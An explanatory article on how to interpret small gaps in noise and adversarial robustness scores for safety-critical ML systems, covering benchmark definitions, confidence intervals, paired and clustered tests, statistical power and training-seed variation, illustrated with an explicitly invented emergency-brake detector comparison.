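# Interpreting small differences in noise and adversarial robustness scores for safety-critical systems

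## What robustness scores measure and what a safety decision needs

The robustness of a machine-learning model is its ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs get worse. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", in a definition quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Cameras collect rain and dirt, microphones pick up traffic, and now and then somebody alters an input on purpose to make the model fail. Developers therefore test models on damaged or manipulated inputs and publish the results as percentages. Two competing models often end up two or three percentage points apart. (A percentage point is the unit of a difference between two percentages: 91% is three percentage points above 88%.)

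A small difference in robustness scores may matter a great deal or hardly at all when the model will run in a car, an aircraft or a hospital. This depends partly on the kind of score, because several quite different measurements are called robustness.

### The scores and how to compute them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model handles correctly. It is not strictly a robustness score, but most robustness scores start from it.

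Corruption robustness is performance on inputs degraded by noise, blur, weather, darkness or similar effects that nobody has chosen in order to fool the model. The standard example of a test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made out of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of damage to the photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost and fog, for instance) and digital effects such as pixelation. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of the test set. A tester runs the model on all of them and notes its error rate $E_{s,c}$ for each severity $s$ and corruption type $c$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the tester then divides by the errors of AlexNet, an older image classifier:

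$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average of the 15 results is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7% when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it, so its error rate was about 77% of AlexNet's on average across the corruption types. Because scores are relative to AlexNet's error rate, a three-point difference between two models is not a difference of three percentage points in accuracy. If AlexNet fails on 80% of the images with some corruption, a three-point difference in corruption error on that type is 2.4 percentage points of accuracy.

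Other benchmarks use other denominators. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that detect objects from a car's cameras and laser scanner under conditions such as fog, snow and sensor failure, each at three severities (fog, for example, cuts visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres). Its resilience score is the share of clean performance that a model keeps under these conditions. Is-Fusion had the best clean detection score, 74.0 points, and kept 62.1% of it, or about 46 points. CMT scored 72.9 and kept 67.2%, or about 49 points. So Is-Fusion leads by about one point on clean data, while CMT leads by about three points on corrupted data and five in resilience.

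Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still handles correctly after a stated attack has altered them within stated limits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the leaderboard that most researchers in image classification use. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the main limit is 8/255, which means the attack may change each colour value of a pixel, stored as a number from 0 to 255, by at most eight steps. On ImageNet the limit is four steps. The attack, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 93.6% accuracy on clean (unaltered) images and 75.28% adversarial accuracy. The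 best model with no defence against attacks reaches 99.5% on clean images, so the most robust model is almost six points less accurate when nobody is attacking.

These limits are part of a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker can see and alter, and what resources the attacker has. RobustBench assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the network. Even with that knowledge, the attacks tried may miss one that would succeed, so Croce and colleagues treat measured adversarial accuracy as an upper bound on the true figure.

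Certified robustness approaches the true figure from below. It is the share of test inputs for which there is a proof that no alteration within stated limits changes the model's output. One way to get the proof, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain at length, is to build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate $L$ as the input changes. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, and one measures the size of an alteration as ordinary Euclidean distance, then no alteration smaller than

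$$\frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can overturn the result. With a margin of 0.5 and $L = 1$ the safe radius is about 0.35. The proof concerns stability only. A model that is confidently wrong gets a certificate that it will stay wrong, so researchers usually publish a stricter figure, certified robust accuracy, which counts only those inputs that the model also classifies correctly.

Unlike the other scores, attack success rate is better for the defender when it is lower. It is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the wrong output it aims for. For chatbots, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the fraction of attacks judged to have elicited undesirable behaviour. The denominator also matters here. For the CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, the attack succeeds on 19.6% of the images the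 model originally classifies correctly (1 − 75.28/93.6), while the model's error rate under attack over all images is 24.7%. Using one measure for the first model and the other for the second would show a gap of about five points between two models with identical accuracies.

### Why noise and attacks call for different readings

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. In symbols, for a model $f$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, a corruption score estimates

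$$\text{average over corruptions } c \text{ of } P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big),$$

while an adversarial score estimates

$$P\big(f(x+\delta) = y \text{ for every allowed alteration } \delta\big).$$

Requiring a model to be correct for every allowed alteration of an image is much stricter than requiring it for nearly all of them. Suppose one in a million of the allowed alterations makes the model fail. A tester who tries 10,000 of them at random has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and for a camera in ordinary use that result is a fair assessment of the image. But an attacker who knows the network can compute which direction of change hurts the model most, follow it, and may well find the failure in a short search, after which the image counts as a failure. Brau and colleagues note that such alterations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

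Training can also improve one kind of robustness without the other. According to the survey of earlier defences in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), adding random perturbations during training makes a model better at withstanding them but leaves its worst-case robustness near zero. The Stanford team whose work CSET summarises evaluated more than 500 models on three image tasks, using five measures of reliability, including adversarial robustness, and found that almost every change to the training improved only one measure. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on other data, which helped on all the measures. A higher score on one measure is therefore generally poor evidence of a higher score on another.

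A safety decision can take into account how often each kind of noise occurs in use. Fog occurs on some share of journeys and sensor noise on some share of nights, so an engineer can weight each corruption score by how often its condition occurs (together, these frequencies are the operational profile). A three-point drop in the error rate in fog can then be converted into a number of errors avoided per year. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that this kind of frequency-weighted measure is more useful when nobody is attacking the system, because it is then enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold.

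No such conversion exists for adversarial accuracy. A model at 75% leaves 25% of the test images open to attack, and a model at 78% leaves 22%. An attacker who can choose the scene will pick a vulnerable one, and both models have plenty of those. The three-point difference matters more if the attacker can't choose the scene, for example because the target is one particular road sign. Its value therefore depends on who the attacker is and what they can access, which the threat model defines.

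### Safety-critical systems and their parts

Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) defines a safety-critical system in the usual way, as one whose failure could injure or kill people, cause large financial losses, or seriously harm the environment. Pacemakers and flight controls are common examples. IEEE's reference page *Safety Critical* also applies the term to single functions and components.

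Many of these systems are also time-critical, so a correct answer after the deadline is a failure. Some deadlines are stricter than others. A video call can continue after a late frame, but an anti-lock brake has to act while the wheel is still locking. None of the scores above measures response time, so a correct classification counts the same whether it took ten milliseconds or two seconds.

Robustness scores measure the model, but whether people are harmed or protected depends on the whole system, which also includes tracking from one frame to the next, control, fallbacks and the people involved. Zhao calls safety "a system property, not a component property", and results for the model and the system can differ greatly. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks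 that hide road signs from a recognition model. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported 51.6% on average. One likely reason is that once these cars have detected a sign, they retain it until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment at which the car might detect it, while one who wants to plant a false sign has to succeed only once, because the car then retains it. The surrounding system does not always weaken an attack. In one case, an attack worked every time on a real car, although the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

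A failure rate also needs a suitable unit. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously from systems that act on demand. Engineers count failures per hour for the first kind, such as flight control software, and failures per demand for the second, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. An automatic emergency brake is closer to the second kind. It monitors the road all the time, but its value depends on how it handles encounters, when it must respond correctly within a limited time, such as when a pedestrian steps into the road.

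### Two detectors for an emergency brake

This example and its numbers are invented. A carmaker developing an automatic emergency brake has two candidate models for detecting pedestrians, A and B. The engineers test both on the same 1,000 degraded frames from 50 video clips, with a pedestrian in every frame. A detects the pedestrian in 91% of the frames and B in 88%, but A takes 100 milliseconds longer to return a result.

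*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case (a structured argument with its evidence) for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency brake. US regulators have been working on a requirement for such brakes in all new cars. At the end of November 2026, they proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The tests would include braking for pedestrians at car speeds of up to 45 miles per hour, at which a car covers two metres in 100 milliseconds.

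The gap between A and B is a difference in corruption robustness, because nobody chose the degraded frames to fool the detectors. Out of 1,000 frames, A misses 90 (9%) and B misses 120 (12%), an absolute difference of three percentage points. A's supplier would probably advertise the relative difference instead, because it looks bigger. A has a quarter fewer misses than B, or equivalently, B has a third more than A.

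How much a three-point difference in score reduces misses in relative terms depends on the level of the scores. A detector that scores 51% has about 6% fewer misses than one that scores 48%, while a detector that scores 99% has 75% fewer than one that scores 96%. The relative reduction is often the more natural measure of harm, since a pedestrian is in danger when the detector misses. Collisions would fall by the same proportion if every missed frame had the same chance of causing one.

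That condition almost certainly fails. The clips average 20 frames each. If B's 120 misses are scattered, two or three to a clip, a tracker that carries the pedestrian's position from one frame to the next might bridge every gap, and the car would brake each time. If A's 90 misses fill four whole clips and half of a fifth, A would never detect four of the pedestrians. A would then be the more dangerous detector, despite having a quarter fewer misses. The misses could just as easily be distributed the other way, with A's scattered and B's concentrated, and the percentages would be the same. The percentages also leave out false alarms, since every test frame contains a pedestrian, as well as the driver, who may brake first, and the 100 milliseconds. The number of collisions therefore can't be calculated from 91% and 88%.

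To choose a detector from these two percentages, the carmaker has to answer four questions, and taking them in order saves work. The first is whether the gap is real. It rests on 30 frames from only 50 clips, and retraining the same two designs might shrink or reverse it, as might a stronger attack if the score is adversarial. The second is whether the degraded frames resemble the rain, dirt and darkness the car will meet, in roughly the right proportions. The third is whether the extra misses would make the car fail to brake in time. The fourth is whether the gap changes the choice, once the carmaker has weighed any harm A prevents by detecting more against any harm it causes by responding later.

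## Check whether the difference exceeds the noise of the test set

On the carmaker's 1,000 frames, detector A finds 30 more pedestrians than detector B. If the engineers rerun both models on those frames, they will get 91% and 88% again. The uncertainty is in how the detectors would score on other frames. If the test car had filmed 50 other clips in similar conditions, the gap might have been five points or one, or B might have scored higher.

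In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities a test score may represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those. The only noise in benchmark accuracy is the model's own inconsistency, which can be large for a chatbot and is zero for a detector that always returns the same output for the same frame. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which items happened to be in the test, so their error bars are wider. NIST notes in its summary of the publication, *New Report*, that some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

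The carmaker needs generalized accuracy, since the car will never encounter the exact test frames again. But generalized accuracy covers only similar frames, so statistics can extend the result to more clips of the kind the engineers filmed, not to weather they never filmed. The intervals below also treat A and B as finished models, so they don't account for what retraining might change.

### The error of one score and of a difference

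Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the basic formulas, treating the test items as random draws from a much larger unseen population. The standard error of a score is roughly how far it would typically land from the true value if one repeated the test with new items. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent items it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 0.90 percentage points for A and 1.03 for B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score, and intervals built this way cover the true value in 95% of repetitions. The interval runs from 89.2% to 92.8% for A and from 86.0% to 90.0% for B.

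The two intervals overlap, and readers of charts often conclude from an overlap that the models are indistinguishable. That is a mistake, because it would take bad luck for A and good luck for B at the same time to close the gap. The right calculation is for the difference itself:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

The standard error of the difference is 1.37 points here, so the 95% confidence interval for the three-point gap is about 0.3 to 5.7 points. This interval just excludes zero, which is what "statistically significant at the 5% level" means.

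Anyone can do this check with two published scores and the number of items, as long as that number counts only the items behind those scores. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 driving models on 9,561 cases, but only 334 of these involve a change of route that the car should carry out at once. On those 334, DrivoR succeeded 19.8% of the time and GoalFlow 15.6%. The four-point gap amounts to 14 cases, and its unpaired interval runs from about −1.6 to 10 points.

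### Pairing the results frame by frame

The unpaired formula suits two models that faced different items. A and B saw the same frames, and some frames are hard for any detector. Suppose (these counts are invented too) that both find the pedestrian in 860 frames and both miss in 70, while only A succeeds in 50 and only B in 20. The engineers score each frame +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these paired differences is again three points. With $b$ frames that only A gets right and $c$ that only B gets right, its standard error is

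$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

The paired standard error is 0.83 points, which gives an interval of about 1.4 to 4.6. Pairing improves precision here as much as testing 2.7 times as many frames would. Miller calls the reduction "free", since scores on the same items usually correlate even between unrelated models. Pairing requires the result for every frame, which evaluators may have to request from a supplier.

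McNemar's test uses the same counts. Frames on which the detectors agree carry no information about which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 70 disagreements would be a coin toss, and

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{70}} \approx 3.6.$$

Equally good detectors would produce a split at least this lopsided about three times in 10,000 (this probability is the p-value, here 0.0003).

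The test has several versions, and with fewer disagreements the choice between them can determine whether a difference counts as significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. Textbooks traditionally recommend the exact version for small samples, but at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, its actual rate averaged only 2%. This makes it far too strict, so it also misses real differences. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. In one of their examples, 16 patients improved after a treatment and 6 got worse. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p version gives 0.035. The simple formula above is also acceptable, as its false-alarm rate never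 exceeded 5.4%.

Engineers should check which version of the test their software applies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that uses the exact version below 25 disagreements and a continuity-corrected version above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both.

### Counting clips instead of frames

The formulas above assume that the 1,000 frames are independent, but they are not. The 20 frames of a clip form a cluster, which is a group of items that resemble one another. They show the same pedestrian on the same road in the same rain. If A handles that scene and B doesn't, A may win several frames in a row, and the formulas will count each win as separate evidence even though they all depend on the chance inclusion of one scene.

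Clustered standard errors correct for it. If $d_i$ is the paired difference on frame $i$ and $\bar d$ the average over all frames, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clips } c}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ in } c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Within each clip, the engineer adds up how far the frames lie above or below the average difference. If the frames scatter in both directions, the deviations largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all lie on the same side, the clip's total is large, and its square increases the standard error. When all clips have the same length, the formula is equivalent to computing one A-minus-B difference per clip and treating the 50 clips as 50 observations.

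A shortcut shows how much this matters. With $m$ frames per clip and a correlation $\rho$ between the frames of a clip, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by the design effect

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3. With 20 frames per clip, the variance rises 6.7 times, so the 1,000 frames give about as much information as 149 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.83 to 2.15 points, the interval becomes about −1.2 to 7.2, and the p-value rises from 0.0003 to 0.16.

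The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it, because the interval starts to include zero once $\rho$ passes about 0.13. Measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated 0.74 for a language model's results on variants of the same mathematics question, and typically about 0.04 for coding systems' results on tasks from the same software repository. Neither figure transfers to pedestrian detectors. The relevant correlation here is also between paired differences, not between scores. A foggy clip in which both detectors fail throughout makes the scores correlate strongly but adds nothing to the difference. The carmaker has to estimate $\rho$ from its own clips.

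Miller found that the clustered standard error can be much larger than the naive one in real data. It was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in many languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) found a similar effect in 27,000 trials from 704 videos, where resampling whole videos instead of single trials made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide.

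The cluster bootstrap, a resampling method, is a common alternative to the formula. The engineer draws 50 clips at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, keeps all frames of each, and computes the gap between A and B. After repeating this a couple of thousand times, the engineer takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) follows this procedure for 6,019 frames from 150 driving scenes, using the same resamples for both methods to keep the pairing.

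Even a clip may be too small a unit to resample. If ten of the 50 clips come from one rainy evening's drive, they share a road, a camera and perhaps a dirty lens. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) therefore reports a second set of intervals, computed by resampling whole driving logs, each with all of its scenes. Intervals that ignore these larger groupings can be unreliable. In a simulation of agents that operate computers, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 17% of the time when only repeated runs of the same task were resampled. Coverage rose to 56% when the resampling also included environment configurations, and to 95% when it included scenarios as well.

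### When the test set is small

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent items follows a bell curve. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that evaluators should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. The paper reports simulations of 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, with known true accuracies. At 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals failed in a similar way.

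The problem is worst near 100%, where safety-critical models ought to score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage often below 90%, and sometimes near 60%, for high accuracies measured on fewer than 50 items. In the extreme case, a detector finds the pedestrian in 50 frames out of 50. The standard formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, avoids this:

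$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 50 out of 50 it runs from 92.9% to 100%, so the detector may still miss one pedestrian in 14.

Their other recommendation is a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $S$ successes in $N$ items, the plausible values follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+N-S$. To compare two models, the evaluator draws a few thousand values from each model's distribution and subtracts one set from the other. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval, and the share of positive differences is the probability that the first model is better. Paired and clustered data need more elaborate versions. In the clustered simulations, only the Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with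 the right coverage at every size, and it did better than the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends.

That comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian methods, because the simulated accuracies came from the distributions these methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched assumptions and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the standard intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, objects instead that Bowyer and colleagues' method for paired scores deteriorates beyond about 125 items. If the pairs are independent, the Bonett–Price interval is a simple substitute. It adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of items, then applies the paired formula. For A and B it gives 1.3 to 4.6, almost the same as before, as expected with 1,000 frames.

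But the carmaker's test has only 50 clips, so it is smaller than it looks. Qiu's results suggest that 50 clips are enough for a cluster bootstrap and that ten would be too few. With 100 mathematics problems from 50 question templates, cluster bootstrap intervals covered the true score 97% of the time. Coverage fell to 93% with 20 templates and 85% with ten. For the formula, one can replace 1.96 with 2.01, the corresponding value for 50 observations, which widens the interval only slightly, to between −1.3 and 7.3.

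Keller and colleagues favour a third approach, generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. Instead of averaging the scores, the analyst models how each result arises. For the two detectors, a suitable model would be

$$\log\frac{p_{jc}}{1-p_{jc}} = \alpha_j + u_c + w_{jc},$$

where $p_{jc}$ is the probability that detector $j$ finds the pedestrian in a frame of clip $c$. The term $\alpha_j$ is the detector's general ability, $u_c$ is how easy the clip is for both detectors, and $w_{jc}$ is how much the clip happens to suit detector $j$. The last two vary randomly from clip to clip, and the analyst estimates by how much.

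In NIST's trial with 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to plain averaging, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check. Mixed models also separate sources of variation that an average combines. The language models scored roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, but on the table questions their answers to any one question were more consistent and their performance varied more from question to question. For the carmaker, a large spread in $w_{jc}$ would mean that each detector does badly on different kinds of scene, and an engineer would want to look at those clips before trusting any average. With 50 clips, though, the estimate of that spread will be rough.

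### How small a gap the test can detect

Power is the probability that a test will find a difference of a given size if it really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest difference that meets this standard is

$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\times SE,$$

which for the clustered comparison of A and B is six points. If A is truly three points better, a test like the carmaker's has only about a 29% chance of showing it. Moreover, the measured gap has to exceed 4.2 points to count as significant, so whenever the test did succeed it would exaggerate A's lead.

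The same formula, turned round, gives the size of test needed. In an example with made-up but reasonable variances, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 independent questions. The detectors disagree less often than his example assumes, and about 600 independent frames would do. With clustered frames, the number of clips needed is

$$k = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right],$$

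where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the paired differences, here 0.069. With $\rho$ at 0.3 and $\delta$ at three points (0.03), the options are as follows.

| Frames per clip | Clips needed | Frames in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 603 | 603 |
| 5 | 266 | 1,330 |
| 20 | 202 | 4,040 |
| No limit | 181 | No limit |

So the carmaker needs about four times as many clips as it has, and labelling more frames from the existing 50 won't help. A clip of any length is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent frames, which is 3.3 here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for human ratings, so some levels of precision can't be reached with any number of observations from one correlated cluster. If filming is expensive and labelling is cheap, 20 frames per clip may still be sensible. If labelling is the main cost, five frames from each of 266 clips give the same precision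 with a third of the labels.

Qiu tested whether such planning works on real results. The spread of a language model's score on 100 mathematics problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Using estimates from other questions, he predicted this growth with a median error of a few percent, after correcting for the limited pool of templates, which the textbook design effect ignores. Road scenes are practically unlimited, so the textbook formula should be adequate for the carmaker. He recommends estimating $\rho$ from earlier systems' results on the same test or from a pilot with at least 15 sources, since smaller pilots were much less reliable. A carmaker that has already run older detectors on its clips can use those results.

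### Comparing many models or many conditions

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single comparison. If the engineers compare two equally good detectors separately on 15 types of corruption, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 54%. Reporting only the p-value for the type on which A looks best would be misleading.

Holm's procedure is a standard correction for multiple comparisons. With 15 comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next by 14 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that falls below the one before it to match. Only adjusted values under 0.05 count as significant. Chandrahas applied the procedure to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.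 One was the 0.8-point gap between the top two models, which would have been significant without correction, with a p-value of about 0.03. Chandrahas had only total scores and so could not pair the models' results question by question, which would probably have left fewer gaps non-significant.

The correction has to cover every comparison the engineers made, including those they leave out of the report. If A and B were the best two of eight candidates, it has to cover all 28 pairs. It is safest to name the one comparison that matters before the test, or to test the two finalists again on fresh clips.

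### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The gap between A and B is not significant once clustering is taken into account, but this doesn't show that the detectors perform equally well. It therefore doesn't justify choosing B because it responds 100 milliseconds sooner. The interval from −1.2 to 7.2 includes zero, but it also includes a seven-point advantage for A, which would mean that B misses far more pedestrians. Almost any two models will show no significant difference on a small enough test, so a supplier with the weaker detector could make it appear equal by filming fewer clips.

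To show that B is good enough, the carmaker would have to state in advance how large a loss it can accept (a non-inferiority margin) and then find that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of two points, B fails this test because the interval extends far beyond the margin.

The result is still useful to someone who has to choose a detector today. The best estimate of the gap is still three points. Assuming no initial preference between the detectors, the clustered data give a probability of about 92% that A finds more pedestrians in clips of this kind. That falls short of the conventional threshold for a scientific finding, but the threshold doesn't account for how serious the consequences of a missed pedestrian or a late response would be.

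## Check whether another training run or a stronger attack would change the result

The intervals computed so far don't account for the role of chance in training detectors A and B. Training starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. If A's supplier retrained the same design on the same data with another seed, the new model would score a little differently.

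The difference between training runs is usually tiny on clean images, but on degraded images it can be as large as the gap between A and B. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments on 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on clean images and 2.4 points on the most heavily pixelated images from ImageNet-C. Two copies picked at random would therefore differ by about 2.7 points on average on those pixelated images. The spread was smaller for other corruptions (0.8 points for contrast, 0.3 for brightness), and a copy's clean accuracy did not predict its accuracy on corrupted images. Training on ordinary photographs determines fairly precisely how a model handles similar photographs, but leaves much of its behavior on pixelated ones undetermined.

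Averaging over a whole benchmark doesn't always remove the variation between training runs. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports eight runs of one training method. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, but on ImageNet-C seven runs scored between 34.2% and 35.8% and the eighth scored 37.6%. The paper calls this variation minimal, and all eight runs beat the baseline's 32.9%, but a rival method at 36% would beat seven of them and lose to the eighth. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a much smaller spread, with five runs of an adversarially trained network scoring between 22.1% and 22.5% under attack. Seed noise therefore has to be measured for each design and each test.

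### Certified robustness across ten seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found much larger effects. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in NASA photographs of Mars. They stopped training when accuracy reached 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost. They then gave a verifier (a program that searches for proofs of robustness) five minutes to certify each of the first 100 test images. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the correlation, across the ten seeds, between a network's score on the first 50 images and its score on the other 50.

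| Images | Alteration limit | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

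Accuracy, by contrast, had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points for the digit networks and 0.198 for the frost networks. Le and Cao compare the spread in certified robustness with the gains reported in 11 papers on improving it. The papers' largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing.

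The digit results clearly exceed every one of those gains. The frost results are weaker evidence. The 11.8 points are the highest of six spreads, and at the other five limits the spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, less than five of the 11 gains. Some of it also comes from testing only 100 images. If the two halves correlate at $r$, a standard correction (the Spearman–Brown formula) estimates that a share

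$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

of the variance would persist on new images. For the frost networks at a limit of 0.0006 that is about 47%, which leaves a lasting spread of roughly four points instead of 5.9. For the digits nearly all of it would persist. With ten seeds these correlations are themselves rough.

A more serious problem is that Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to make proofs easy. If the verifier runs out of time, the image counts as uncertified even if no harmful alteration exists, so part of the spread may reflect how hard each network is to analyse. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, measured seed variation for six methods designed to produce certifiable networks, using three seeds for each of five combinations of dataset and limit. Three seeds give a poor estimate of any one spread, but all 30 estimates of the standard deviation of certified accuracy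 were between 0.03 and 0.68 points. For networks like these, a gain of two points is unlikely to be due to the seed alone, so Le and Cao's spread can't be applied to every method in their survey.

### When the seed matters to a buyer

A carmaker installs one fixed set of weights (the numbers a network has learned). Seed variation undermines the claim that one training method is better than another when each was run once, but it doesn't invalidate the results for a particular network. If one of the digit networks gets proofs for 95 of the 100 images, those proofs hold however badly the other nine networks did. Le and Cao object that picking the best seed amounts to tuning on the test data. They are right that this inflates the score, but testing the chosen network on new images gives an unbiased one. On the digits, the two halves agree so closely that the best run would very probably have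 stayed well above average on new images.

The seed does matter when a supplier retrains, for example to add data or support a new camera. Suppose A's design scores three points higher than B's on average, and each design's scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. After both suppliers retrain, B would score higher about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation were 2.4 points, as measured on pixelated images, B would score higher 19% of the time. Each new version therefore needs its own test.

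Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, show how to include this variation when the comparison is between designs. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds, then

$$SE_{\text{total}}^2 = SE_{A-B}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2.$$

If the standard deviation between training runs is one point for each detector, the clustered interval for the gap between A and B, which was −1.2 to 7.2 points, widens to −2.0 to 8.0. Testing on more clips would reduce only the sampling error, not the variation between runs. Even with unlimited clips, a gap below about 2.8 points would not be significant with one run per design. Averaging five runs of each would lower that threshold to 1.2. In their simulations of medical imaging, Sanchez and colleagues likewise found that when seed variation is one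 point, a confident claim requires a difference of more than three points. They took the one-point figure from studies with at most 188 test cases, and expect less variation on larger test sets.

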